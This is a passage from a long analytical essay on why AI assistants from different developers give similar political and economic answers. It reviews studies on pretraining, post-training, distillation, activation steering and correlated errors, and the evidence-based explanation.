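
Their own data count against this explanation. Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, but the voter's opposition to constitutional change affected its recommendations more than it affected GPT-5 Mini's (97 points compared with 66). Giving Grok access to posts on X as well as the web changed each party's share of recommendations by at most 2 points.

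In the most informative check, the researchers repeated the test after the election with web search switched off. The tilt towards the Communists shrank considerably in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models showed little change. Averaged over the issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the chance of a Communist recommendation.

| Model | With search | Without search |
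|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Search may therefore strengthen the pattern in some models, but it can't be the main cause in most of them. The party's freely available pages may also have been in the pretraining text, which would explain why the pattern persists without search, but Miyazaki and Hall did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is the order of the parties in the prompt. It was always the same, with the Communists ahead of the other two left-wing parties, and a model might choose the first party that fits.

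Search can also make answers differ more. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that giving models articles aimed at foreign audiences widened the differences between their answers in different languages.

### Separating documents from the kind of writing

Researchers could settle the question by training new models from scratch on text they have divided or altered. They could split one large corpus in half, remove passages that appear in both halves, and train several models on each half with the same method. In a third version, they would keep the subjects and the quality of the writing but reverse the balance of opinion on economic policy, so that three quarters of the documents with a position on free markets favored them.

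All the models would then complete sentences about new policy questions, without any post-training. If shared documents cause the agreement, models trained on the same half should agree more often than models trained on different halves. If the kind of writing causes it, models trained on different halves should agree just as often as models trained on the same half, and models trained on the altered corpus should take the opposite position on free markets.

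Training on the altered corpus might also leave the models' answers unchanged. If models still opposed free markets after training on mostly favorable arguments, something other than how often each opinion appears would have to explain their answers, such as the quality of the arguments or the facts reported alongside them. The talkie project shows that a small team can train a matched pair of 13-billion-parameter models. It is harder to change the balance of opinion without also changing the evidence in the text, because documents that favor a policy tend to report the findings that support it.

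## Whether post-training explains the agreement

A base model may defend an interest-rate rise in one reply and attack it in the next, while an assistant usually keeps to one position or one way of avoiding a position. Post-training is the obvious source of this consistency, which a shared lean in the training text wouldn't explain. If developers reward the same kinds of answers, their models could agree even if they started from different text.

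### How training on answers narrows the range

A model learns tone and format as well as content from the example answers in the first step of post-training. If most examples about politics begin by calling the issue complex, the model may begin that way on issues the examples never mention. A small set of documents can create a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

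Preference judgements come next. While training the model towards the answers that raters prefer, developers limit how far it can move from where it started. In the standard version of this method, perfectly successful training would give each answer the probability

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* ÷ *β*)

where *r* is the reward, a number for how much raters like the answer, and *β* is the strength of the limit. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

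Suppose two invented base models, Elm and Fir, are asked whether to accept more unemployment for faster disinflation. Raters have no preference between yes and no, but they like a survey of both sides so much that exp(*r* ÷ *β*) is 50 times as large for the survey as for either answer.

| Answer | Elm, before | Fir, before | Elm, after | Fir, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
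| No | 30% | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Survey of both sides | 20% | 10% | 93% | 85% |

The chance that the two models give the same kind of answer rises from 32 to 79 percent, but neither model's leaning on the question itself has changed. Elm still favors "yes" by 5 to 3 and Fir still favors "no" by 5 to 1, so they would disagree again if a researcher ruled out the survey as an answer. If raters had instead preferred "no" by the same factor of 50, both models would answer "no" over 95 percent of the time. A strong enough preference among raters can therefore outweigh almost any difference in pretraining.

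Raters with no political preference can also make models agree. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that people tend to prefer answers that base models already find likely, even among equally correct answers. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability, the formula raises every old probability to a power greater than 1. With a power of 4, a model that favored "no" by 60 to 40 would favor it by 84 to 16. Two models that both started with that lean would match 72 percent of the time instead of 52, but two that started with opposite leans would match 28 percent of the time instead of 48. Pretraining would then determine which answer a model favors, and post-training would make the model give that answer more consistently.

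Research on the separate stages suggests that training on example answers shapes a model's values more than preference training does, but that preference training does more to reduce the variety of its answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the values in the example answers persist through later training. Widely used preference datasets barely change them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference training could override the earlier values when the researchers made artificial datasets in which the two sets of answers differed more in their values. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that variety survives training on examples and falls during preference training. After preference training, all of a model's answers to a question meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions.

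A model can give similar answers each time without giving the same answers as other models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to open-ended requests on 25 measures of meaning, wording, layout and style. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases of five model families, each model's answers became more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21 such measures. In the two post-training pipelines the paper followed, each model's distinctive habits appeared during training on examples, and later stages generally made the models' answers more similar in meaning. These results are evidence that post-training doesn't make models more alike in every respect, but the measures don't record political positions.

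### The same opinions in different base models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested directly whether the same post-training moves different base models in the same way. They used base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and American survey questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently. There were 200 such questions for political parties. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group's majority rose in steps from none to all.

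All three base models moved towards whichever group supplied more of the answers, and they overshot. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic, a model would side with Democrats on more than 70 percent of the questions where it matched either party. The models also shifted on questions the training had not covered, though by less. The choice and order of training methods affected the overshoot more than the choice of base model did. Letting the models reason before they answered largely removed the overshoot but not the shift.

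Post-training on the same opinions can therefore give similar opinions to models with different pretraining. But the training sets contained only opinion questions, while few documents in OLMo's post-training data take a political side. Such a small share of political examples might have a weaker effect, or one that depends more on what the base model already favored.

A political lean from early training can also survive later training meant to balance it. Liu and colleagues first trained versions of Meta's Llama to side with one party, then retrained them on a balanced set of answers. A second round of training on examples removed the lean, but preference training with the same balanced mix left most of it in place, and a strongly partisan version needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle.

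### Before and after post-training

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of real models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put questions from 15 American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They scored how similar these probabilities were to the answers of different groups of Americans, with 1 meaning identical. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models, davinci, with a later post-trained model.

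| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base models of both companies were most similar to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models were relatively closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, groups that resemble the raters described in an OpenAI paper on its training method. But the post-trained text-davinci-003 was less similar to every group than the base model davinci was, with the smallest drop for liberals. One reason is that it typically put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single answer, and no group of people is that united. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers came close to the most common opinion among liberals and moderates. AI21's post-trained model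 still resembled the base models, so post-training did not have the same effect at both companies.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar loss across newer model families. Base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, and the gap widened with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, looked at slant. They gave 11 models 89 political statements in 30 different forms, three times each, and had a classifier label the 88,110 free-text answers. A model's score was

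(net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) ÷ 2

where net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The base models scored around zero. In all three open families with both kinds of model (Falcon, Llama and Mistral), the post-trained versions were further left.

A score of zero is ambiguous evidence that post-training creates the slant, because a model that agreed with every statement, left-wing or right-wing, would also score zero. The base models' scores also changed greatly with the wording of the prompt. One version of Llama 2 looked strongly right-wing when the prompt included "please respond" and moderately left-wing when it asked for an opinion. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier was unsure of them, and they discarded more from the base models.

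Their results are therefore compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found the finished assistant's positions already present, though often weak, in OLMo's base model. On two of the eight issues, the base model's position was not statistically significant. A smaller test with unstable prompts could easily miss a weak lean that appears only after thousands of answers. Unless OLMo is unusual, post-training most likely makes an existing lean on domestic politics stronger and steadier.

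### Post-training that pulls models apart

International disputes give a different result. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small open models, four from Chinese developers and three from Western ones. They wrote 79 scenarios about a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down a military plane that had entered its airspace. The models had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' names and the order of the answers to separate a preference for a country from a preference for a role or an answer's position.

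Scores are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favor China. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

| Chinese model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Models from Meta, Google and France's Mistral all moved against China. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country.

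Here post-training reduced agreement. The base models' scores were all within 0.6 of one another, excluding GLM, whose published base version may already have been trained on some post-training data. The post-trained models' scores ranged from −2.77 to +2.91. Most of that spread came from Qwen and Mistral, and without them the post-trained models were within 1.2 of one another.

The evidence that nationality sets the direction is modest. A result of six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Mistral's score is unreliable because, in English, it gave only 9 percent of its probability to the two permitted answers. Qwen's preference fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first. Even so, the contrast between Qwen's base and finished versions is hard to attribute to pretraining.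 Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have a preference that their test can't detect, but the same test easily detected one in the finished Qwen.

Post-training could therefore produce both the agreement on domestic policy and the disagreement about China. Developers everywhere may reward similar answers about welfare or gender equality, while Chinese and Western developers have different reasons to care about how their models describe China. DeepSeek's answers fit this explanation because they matched other models' answers on most disputes but not on those involving China.

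Comparisons of base and finished models also assume that post-training has had no influence on the base model, an assumption that is becoming less safe. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. A base model trained on an assistant's text may already have some of the assistant's opinions, which a comparison would wrongly attribute to pretraining.

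### What 15,000 people chose and 21 models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers people want with those models give. For this study, called Community Alignment, researchers at Meta wrote 60 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests in their own language and chose the best of four answers.

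Three of the four answers in each set differed in values, usually along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each set had one answer from each end and a balanced answer in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, and the main analysis excluded cases where people chose it. The other answers scored 0 for traditional or survival values, 0.5 for balanced, and 1 for secular or self-expression values. Each person's score on a dimension was the average score of the answers they chose.

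Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in their own words, 20 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. Its judgements were 80 to 91 percent accurate on answers the researchers wrote, depending on the language and dimension. People in every country were spread over all four combinations of values, but nearly all the models' scores in English fell in the secular, self-expressive combination.

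Zhang and colleagues summarize the gap by saying that the models' English answers align with only 41 percent of human preference scores. They took the lowest score that the models reached on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 59 percent would dislike the models' answers.

Part of the spread among people is also noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, each person answered only about seven per dimension. If people picked among the three value-based answers at random, their average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores used all the requests, so they varied less by chance. But noise can't explain why all 21 models landed in the same corner. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional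 and survival values.

The researchers next checked whether the models could write the missing answers. When a model answered a request four separate times, the set of four included a traditional answer in 15 percent of cases and a survival answer in 30 percent, on average across the models. The researchers then asked for all four answers at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". This instruction didn't name any values, but the figures rose to 60 percent for traditional answers and 53 percent for survival answers.

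If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, a 15 percent chance of getting at least one in four answers would mean about 4 percent for each. A user would have to ask the same thing about 25 times to expect a single traditional answer. Yet the same models usually included one when asked for variety, so they must have learned how to write it but don't tend to offer it unprompted. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more randomness in the choice of words doesn't necessarily mean more variety in values.

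This matters for post-training because raters can only choose among the answers they see. A religious rater who gets four secular answers has to prefer one of them, and the developer learns nothing about what that rater wanted. Zhang and colleagues tested four standard methods of adapting a model, using an older dataset with answers from 21 models. All four struggled to teach a model the values that those answers lacked. The methods worked much better with sets of deliberately different answers from just one model. Recruiting more varied raters would therefore do little unless the answers they choose from also vary.

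The study doesn't include base models, so it can't show that post-training created the common default. But it does show how ordinary preference training could keep such a default in place, even with representative raters. The requests were also about everyday matters, so the results may not carry over to questions about windfall taxes or interest rates.

### Learning from other models' answers

Developers can also train one model (the student) on answers generated by another (the teacher), a method called distillation. It is cheaper than paying people to write examples, and the student learns the teacher's tendencies along with its skills. If several companies use the same teacher, or teachers that already resemble one another, their models may become alike even if the companies share no raters or rules.

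Liu and colleagues used their opinionated versions of Llama as teachers for smaller models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. The students acquired the teachers' preferences even though the training text covered other tasks and had no explicit opinion questions. A developer could therefore import a teacher's slant even after removing every political question from a distillation dataset.

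Some cases of distillation between companies' models are public. The version of DeepSeek R1 in the German election study was Meta's Llama after training on R1's answers, and the developers of talkie used conversations with Claude. Distillation may also explain why the leading assistants resemble one another, but this is only a suspicion because their developers don't publish the post-training data. Copying could also happen by accident, since the web now contains a great deal of text written by assistants, and later models are pretrained on it.

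The pattern of answers can't show whether post-training explains the agreement. DeepSeek agrees with American models on most international disputes, as one would expect if it had learned from an American assistant and its developer had then changed its answers about China. But similar pretraining text would produce the same pattern.

### When every model presents both sides

The invented models Elm and Fir came to agree because raters rewarded answers that described both sides. Some developers and the United States government have stated a similar preference. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described tests of political even-handedness. OpenAI's test checks for problems such as a model stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. Anthropic's test gives a model paired requests from opposing political positions and compares how well it helps with each. A July 2025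 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid taking sides. xAI has at times taken a different approach, as in July 2025, when it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 unfinished sentences before and after post-training. The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It predicted that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be a disaster, and it called abortion access a right. After post-training, the model gave balanced text on every political prompt. For example, it described what Medicare for All is and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

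Tam also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic messages. The 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and only 0.40 in the finished one. When Tam pushed the activations towards particular partisan themes, the base model's text shifted to match. One push made it call federal diversity programs "a joke", and another made it call them a moral imperative. The finished model stayed balanced under the same pushes.

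But post-training had not erased the political content. In the earlier work, pushing the finished model harder along the main partisan direction made it write partisan text. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects a model's knowledge of partisan positions from what it writes. The evidence comes from one small model. The direction was also found in the finished version, so the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship.

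If other models work the same way, a rule to present both sides would raise agreement between default answers without removing the underlying differences. Researchers would then find strong agreement in open-ended tests and less in forced-choice tests. Tam also suggests that the left lean in forced-choice tests may be an artifact of the format. That can't be the whole explanation, since American readers also saw a left lean in models' ordinary answers.

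The rules have not made the assistants uniform so far. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini nearly always presented both sides and GPT-5.5 seldom did. No one seems to have measured whether different companies' models agreed more after the companies adopted their rules.

Agreement of this kind would also be less worrying than three identical verdicts, because someone who gets the same survey of arguments from three assistants at least learns that there is a dispute. But the surveys could all omit the same arguments, and the user would have no way to notice. Scoring each model's even-handedness separately would not reveal this. Researchers would have to compare which arguments different models include, for instance whether they all mention that inflation reduces the real value of savings.

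### Changing a model's opinions on purpose

Experiments that deliberately change a model's opinions show how firmly pretraining fixes them. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) applied preference training to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, using 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos. In one version the preferred response was always left-wing, and in another it was always right-wing.

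The training moved both models in the intended direction on most issues. Right-wing training had the larger effect because the models had started left of center. Weeber and colleagues tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and the opinions shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. When the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of agreeing or disagreeing, nearly all versions still leaned left, but the right-trained versions leaned left the least.

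A company that collects most of its preference judgements in English could thus give its users in other languages the same default answers. The transfer is probably less complete outside Western Europe. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the political compass test to seven post-trained models in 14 languages and found that every model's answers differed significantly between languages. Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the center than English ones.

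Gurgurov and colleagues also changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers without training it. They averaged the model's activations for liberal texts and for conservative texts and took the difference. As the model answered, they added this difference to a quarter of its attention heads (the components that relate words to one another). This moved its compass scores in the chosen direction. The texts were in English, but the method also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

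The method can damage the model, though. Steering towards liberal answers in Turkish, at the middle of three strengths, left about 33 of the 62 answers unusable, compared with fewer than one before steering. A political score based on the remaining answers is weak evidence of the model's opinions.

Developers who wanted their models to disagree on economic policy could therefore probably do so without new pretraining. Arya and some versions of Grok still leaned left despite their makers' stated aims, which suggests that doing this well across all subjects is harder than in these experiments. The experiments also don't show what produced the agreement among existing assistants, since post-training can change opinions that it may not have formed.

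### Swapping the two stages

Researchers could test this directly by taking base models from four developers and post-training a separate copy of each on each of several public datasets, including OLMo's. They would then give all the resulting assistants new policy statements and measure how often their answers agree. If post-training explains the agreement, assistants with the same post-training but different base models should agree much more often than assistants with the same base model but different post-training. The opposite result would point to pretraining.

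The researchers would also need to measure each base model's lean on each statement before post-training, using enough wordings to detect a weak lean. Suppose two base models lean in opposite directions on a windfall tax. If the same post-training brings them to the same answer, the post-training supplied the opinion. If each model instead becomes more certain of its original side, post-training only amplified the lean from pretraining. Each assistant should answer both freely and with a forced choice, because models like Elm and Fir would agree in one format and disagree in the other.

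Two further versions would separate the possible sources of agreement within post-training. In the first, the researchers would remove all political content from the data to test whether general habits such as caution are enough to produce agreement. In the second, they would replace the human-written example answers with answers from a single commercial assistant. If agreement then rose sharply, distillation would become a much more plausible explanation for why real assistants give similar answers.

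Researchers can run this experiment on small open models, but the results may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that make those models could run the same comparison by exchanging post-training data with a rival or by giving an outside evaluator access to their base models and post-training data.

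## Whether models agree because the evidence points one way

A third explanation for the agreement is that research supports one answer, which competent models should find even if they share no training text or raters. If each model independently reaches the supported answer 95 percent of the time, two models will match on 90.5 percent of yes-or-no questions (0.95² + 0.05²), and they could disagree more often only by being wrong more often.

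### A settled statement and a disputed one

This explanation works well for rent control. The Clark Center's *Housing in New York* asked its American panel whether a four-year freeze on rents for the city's rent-stabilized apartments would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Of the 41 economists who answered, 32 disagreed, 6 were uncertain and 3 agreed. Several explained that current tenants would gain but other people would find fewer apartments, because tenants would stay put, owners would convert buildings to condominiums and developers would build less. The panel was equally skeptical of a national 5 percent cap on rent increases by large landlords, which the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* describes as possibly popular with some voters. Weighted by confidence, 74 percent disagreed that the cap would make middle-income Americans substantially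 better off, and 2 percent agreed.

The research could explain why models all deny that a rent freeze would make affordable housing easier to find, but not why they would all oppose the freeze. Someone who cares most about current tenants could accept all the economists' forecasts and still favor a freeze.

Economists are much less united on whether a central bank could raise its inflation target from 2 to 3 percent without changing the long-run costs of inflation for households. The Clark Center's *The Economics* (2025) reports that when its European panel was asked about the European Central Bank, 41 percent agreed, 41 percent disagreed and 19 percent were uncertain. In the American panel, which was asked about the Federal Reserve, 52 percent disagreed. Participants at a Clark Center conference suggested that the panels had different experiences in mind, because strong demand had caused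 most of America's recent inflation, while expensive imported energy had caused most of Europe's. Both panels had access to the same research, so careful readers can reach different answers from it.

### What the explanation predicts

If models agree because of the evidence, they should agree less where experts are divided. They should also seldom make the same mistake, since the evidence would lead them to right answers and their errors would arise independently. Those errors also shouldn't favor one political side.

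The prediction about mistakes needs a qualification, because careful readers of the same misleading study will all be wrong in the same way. Shared mistakes therefore count against the idea that models agree because they are right, but not necessarily against the idea that they agree because they were trained on the same research.

Models agree less on the expert panel's statements where economists are divided, but their rate of agreement is still about twice the economists'. The models' stated confidence is a further check, because a model that follows the evidence should be less sure when the evidence is mixed. Gürdal and Torul found that all five flagship models reported less confidence as the economists' ratings spread out, but by very different amounts. When the standard deviation of those ratings rose by one step on the five-step scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence by about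 2.5 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1 by only 0.7. On this measure, the evidence explanation fits Claude's answers fairly well but not Grok's. The models' average confidence was 7.5 overall, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

### Economic findings with a political side

Supporters of free markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment because it makes labor more expensive, while supporters of government intervention expect employment not to fall. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used published findings on questions like this one to test whether models' errors favor one side.

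The findings come from the benchmark in *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which draws on working papers later published in eight leading economics and finance journals. A language model went through each paper three times and extracted cause-and-outcome pairs, and the researchers kept those that turned up at least twice. Each pair is labelled increase, decrease, no significant effect or mixed, according to the paper's preferred result. Three other models then scored the entries, and the researchers removed the weak ones, which left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

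Lee and colleagues identified the contested findings by asking four models what result each political camp would expect. They hid the result but showed the paper's title, which may sometimes reveal it. The models' majority answers for the two camps differed in 1,056 cases. The published finding matched one camp's expected result in 878 of these cases, with 507 matching that of supporters of intervention and 371 matching that of supporters of markets. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94 percent of them and the other 98 percent.

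Twenty models then read a description of each setting and predicted the effect. Closed models were about 14 percentage points less accurate on contested findings than on others, and open models about 12 points less accurate. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3 percent of the findings that suited supporters of intervention and 59.8 percent of those that suited supporters of markets. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the pro-intervention findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the pro-market ones. When the researchers tried five other wordings of the prompt on 16 of the models, the average gap hardly changed.

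Lee and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically less reliable in one ideological direction. But a model with no political preference could produce the same gap by guessing sensibly. Of the 878 findings, 57.7 percent suited supporters of intervention. Suppose a model knows the answer to 30 percent of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7 percent of the time because published findings lean that way. Its accuracy would be

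- pro-intervention findings: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.577 = 70.4 percent
- pro-market findings: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.423 = 59.6 percent

These are almost exactly the real averages. The assumed 30 percent sets the overall accuracy, but the gap follows from the balance of the findings. The calculation simplifies, since real models could also answer "no effect" or "mixed". Still, when the models' predictions matched either side, they matched the intervention side 59.5 percent of the time, less than two percentage points above its share of the published findings.

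Lee and colleagues also compared 352 findings from each side that were similar in subject and difficulty, and the gap shrank only to 9.5 points. This makes it unlikely that the gap arose just because the pro-market findings were harder, although the difficulty ratings came from GPT-5 mini, one of the models tested. The comparison doesn't rule out sensible guessing, because using the same number of findings from each side doesn't change how a model guesses.

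The direction of the errors is a better test. The guessing model in the example makes as many errors towards markets as towards intervention, because it guesses the market side less often but is wrong more often when it does. A model that made more errors towards one side would therefore lean further that way than the published findings do. The table shows six of the 20 models. In the last column, a positive number means more errors favored intervention.

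| Model | Right on pro-intervention findings | Right on pro-market findings | Surplus per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +16.9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −10.2 |

GPT-5.2 has a gap of 10 points in accuracy but almost no surplus, which is what sensible guessing would produce. Across all 20 models, the surplus averages about 4 errors in 100 towards intervention. It is positive for 15 models, which lean a little further towards intervention than the journals do, and negative for the other five. Those five include the three models that were most accurate on contested findings (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast). If future, better models also lack this lean, the explanation that models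 agree because of the evidence will become more plausible for questions of this kind, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Post-training seems to have caused the lean in two of Alibaba's models. The base versions of Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 8B had surpluses close to zero (−2.0 and +1.9), which rose to +9.6 and +16.9 after post-training. Evidence could explain this change only if post-training taught the models some economics that favors intervention, which seems unlikely.

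### Whether the answer key is skewed

All of this treats published findings as the truth. Journals may prefer some results to others, and economists choose which policies to study. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such selection could skew their answer key even if every paper in it is sound.

If journals overstate the case for intervention, a model that accurately reproduces the balance of published findings is still biased about the economy. If they understate it, some of the models' apparent lean is correct. The test can't distinguish these cases. Lee and colleagues controlled for whether the published effect was an increase or a decrease, which reduced the advantage of pro-intervention findings by about a tenth. This accounts for models being better at predicting increases than decreases, but not for which studies went unpublished.

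Models seem to have learned a well-known bias in published research. Journals publish few studies that find no effect, and such results are also rare in EconCausal. Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, which correctly predicted 78 percent of increases and 64 percent of decreases but only 19 percent of the cases with no significant effect. Models from every developer could therefore agree that a new policy will have an effect because their training data include few studies that found none.

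### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests measure shared mistakes more directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, looking only at questions both got wrong. They used two public collections of test results, largely the same ones that Jo and colleagues later used to study question difficulty.

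| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked a wrong answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. The published regression for HELM implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. For two models one standard deviation above the average, the figure is 74 percent. Being from the same company added only 2 percentage points.

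Models that are getting better at finding the truth could still converge on the same errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts three quarters of the models that go wrong while the others attract an eighth each. Two independent models that both go wrong will then match 59 percent of the time. Test writers make some wrong answers tempting on purpose, so a baseline that assumes models pick among them at random is too low. A few errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues concede that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth, and that some questions may be harder than others.

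Tempting wrong answers don't explain all of the overlap. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Independent reasoning wouldn't produce nearly identical mistakes on about a fifth of the test.

Comparing the models with people would show how much of the remaining overlap is unusual. If students who missed a question also chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, the models' shared mistakes would need no special explanation.

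### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts are closer to contested questions, because informed people disagree about them until the event. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes Spiro already knew. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

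Some outcomes may have been in the models' training text. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as probable leaks because all three models gave the right answer with more than 95 percent confidence. Removing these questions changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaks to all three models don't explain the correlation. The rule would miss an outcome that was in the training text of only one or two models.

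A more serious problem is that this definition of error creates a correlation between any two forecasters. If a coup surprises everyone, all the forecasts are too low, however independently people made them. In the extreme case, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have errors with a correlation of 1. For two forecasters whose numbers are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, but equally variable, the correlation is

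*r* = Var(outcome) ÷ (Var(outcome) + Var(forecast))

If half of the questions resolve as "yes", the variance of the outcome is 0.25. If forecasters draw random numbers between 0 and 1, the variance of their forecasts is about 0.083. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083), or about 0.75, almost the same as the figure for the three models. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions like these.

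The models' low accuracy also makes the high correlations between them harder to interpret. On the questions without likely leaks, their average squared errors were 0.21 to 0.25, and answering 50 percent every time would have given 0.25. The Metaculus community scored 0.10. Forecasters with little information can't anticipate many outcomes, and those surprises account for most of their error. The high correlations are therefore not evidence that the models share an outlook, though they don't rule it out.

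Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Random surprises should go in both directions over hundreds of questions, so this looks like a real mistake that the models share. Spiro suggests that models inherit such mistakes from human writing, because the Metaculus community was too optimistic on many of the same subjects before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, both the models and the community were about 25 points too high. But this comparison includes only 16 technology questions from that period, and a few surprising outcomes would have pushed both averages in the same direction.

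A better measure would subtract the community's forecast from each model's forecast, with both based only on information available at the time. Unexpected outcomes would then not affect the measure. If two models still tended to be above or below the community on the same questions, they would share something that informed people lacked.

### What evidence can't decide

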